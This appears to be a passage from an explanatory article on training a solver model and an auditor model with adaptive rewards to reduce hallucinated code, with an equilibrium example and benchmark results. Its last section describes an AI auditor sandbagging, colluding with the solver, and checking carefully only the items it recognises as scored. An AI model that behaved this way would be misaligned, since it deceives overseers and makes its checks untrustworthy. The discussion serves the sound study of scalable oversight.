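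Economists call this a mixed equilibrium, because both sides vary their behaviour from one answer to the next. For example, let r_A be 1, r_M be −1 and Ω be 0.5. Let the auditor gain 1 for a catch, and lose 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.12 for each audit. The solver then produces flawed answers 20% of the time, and the auditor checks a quarter of all answers. The table shows the effect of changing one reward at a time.

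| Change | Flawed answers | Answers audited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 25% |
| The solver loses 3 instead of 1 when caught | 20% | 12.5% |
| The auditor gains 2 instead of 1 for a catch | 10.5% | 25% |
| Each audit loses 0.01 instead of 0.12 | 10% | 25% |

In equilibrium, a harsher penalty for the solver halves the number of audits, since fewer are needed to keep the solver in check, but it doesn't reduce flawed answers. To reduce them, the designer has to make auditing more rewarding.

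As in the collapse theorems for accuracy pay, the reason is that a checker gains little from checking when there are few flaws to find. If a harsh penalty cuts the share of flawed answers to 5%, an audit changes the auditor's reward by 0.05 − 0.095 − 0.12 = −0.165, so training makes audits rarer. Once audits are rare enough, the solver again gains from giving flawed answers.

Real training may never settle at the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it generally isn't stable, so that two models adjusting to each other can drift away from it. It also isn't what the designer wants, which is sound answers and few audits. They therefore change the rewards as training goes on:

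1. A controller picks one of eight sets of rewards.
2. The solver trains on it while the auditor stays fixed, and then the auditor trains while the solver stays fixed.
3. The designer tests both on new tasks and gives the results a value. A sound answer that the auditor leaves alone counts 1, a caught error 0.5, a refusal to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1.
4. The controller updates its estimate for that set of rewards and picks again, favouring sets that have done well or that it has rarely tried.

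They tested the method on programming tasks with a version of Qwen2.5-7B built for coding. The solver wrote a program or declined. The auditor either wrote a test that it predicted the program would fail or left the program unchallenged. Prepared tests showed which programs worked, so the experiment didn't need the random reviews that Agarwal and colleagues propose for work that can't be tested automatically.

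A wrong program that the solver submits counts as a hallucination. On tasks held back from training, hallucinations fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all attempts and refusals. The best comparison method, which trained both models with fixed rewards, ended at 59.8%, so the adaptive method's rate was 52% lower. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming problems, the adaptive method's rate was 56.75%, which was 32% lower than the 84% for a pair trained with a fixed reward for correctness.

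Much of the second improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptive solver solved fewer tasks than the one trained with the fixed correctness reward, although a larger share of the programs it submitted were right. Judged by the designer's own values, it did worse there than the untrained model. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so part of the difference could be luck. These rates measure the solver's mistakes and are therefore only indirect evidence about whether the auditor became more careful.

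### A model with aims of its own

All these calculations assume that the grader's behaviour follows the reward. Agarwal and colleagues mention that it might not, because a model might sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability) or the solver and the auditor might collude.

Suppose the auditor in the example also gained 0.5, by its own standards, from every flawed answer that got through. Catching a flaw would then be worth only half as much to it, and the share of flawed answers in equilibrium would rise from 20% to 37%. If it gained 0.88 or more, it would never audit. A larger reward for catches could make up for this, but the designer doesn't know whether the auditor has such a private gain or how large it is. Stating losses in a prompt is no safer, because a loss such as ten hours of a client's time affects the decision only if the model gives it weight.

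Such a model could also respond to the reward during training and behave differently afterwards. If it can tell which items count towards its score, it can check only those carefully, like a rater who recognises the golden questions. It would then score very well, and training would reinforce its habit of carefully checking only the scored items.

A model might instead never show the behaviour the designer wants to reward. If none of the reviews that GRPO compares contains a real check, the reward has nothing to reinforce, and the scores look the same whether the model can't do the check or won't. Agarwal and colleagues present their rewards as an addition to containment and limits on what a model may do, and recommend keeping those safeguards in both training and use.
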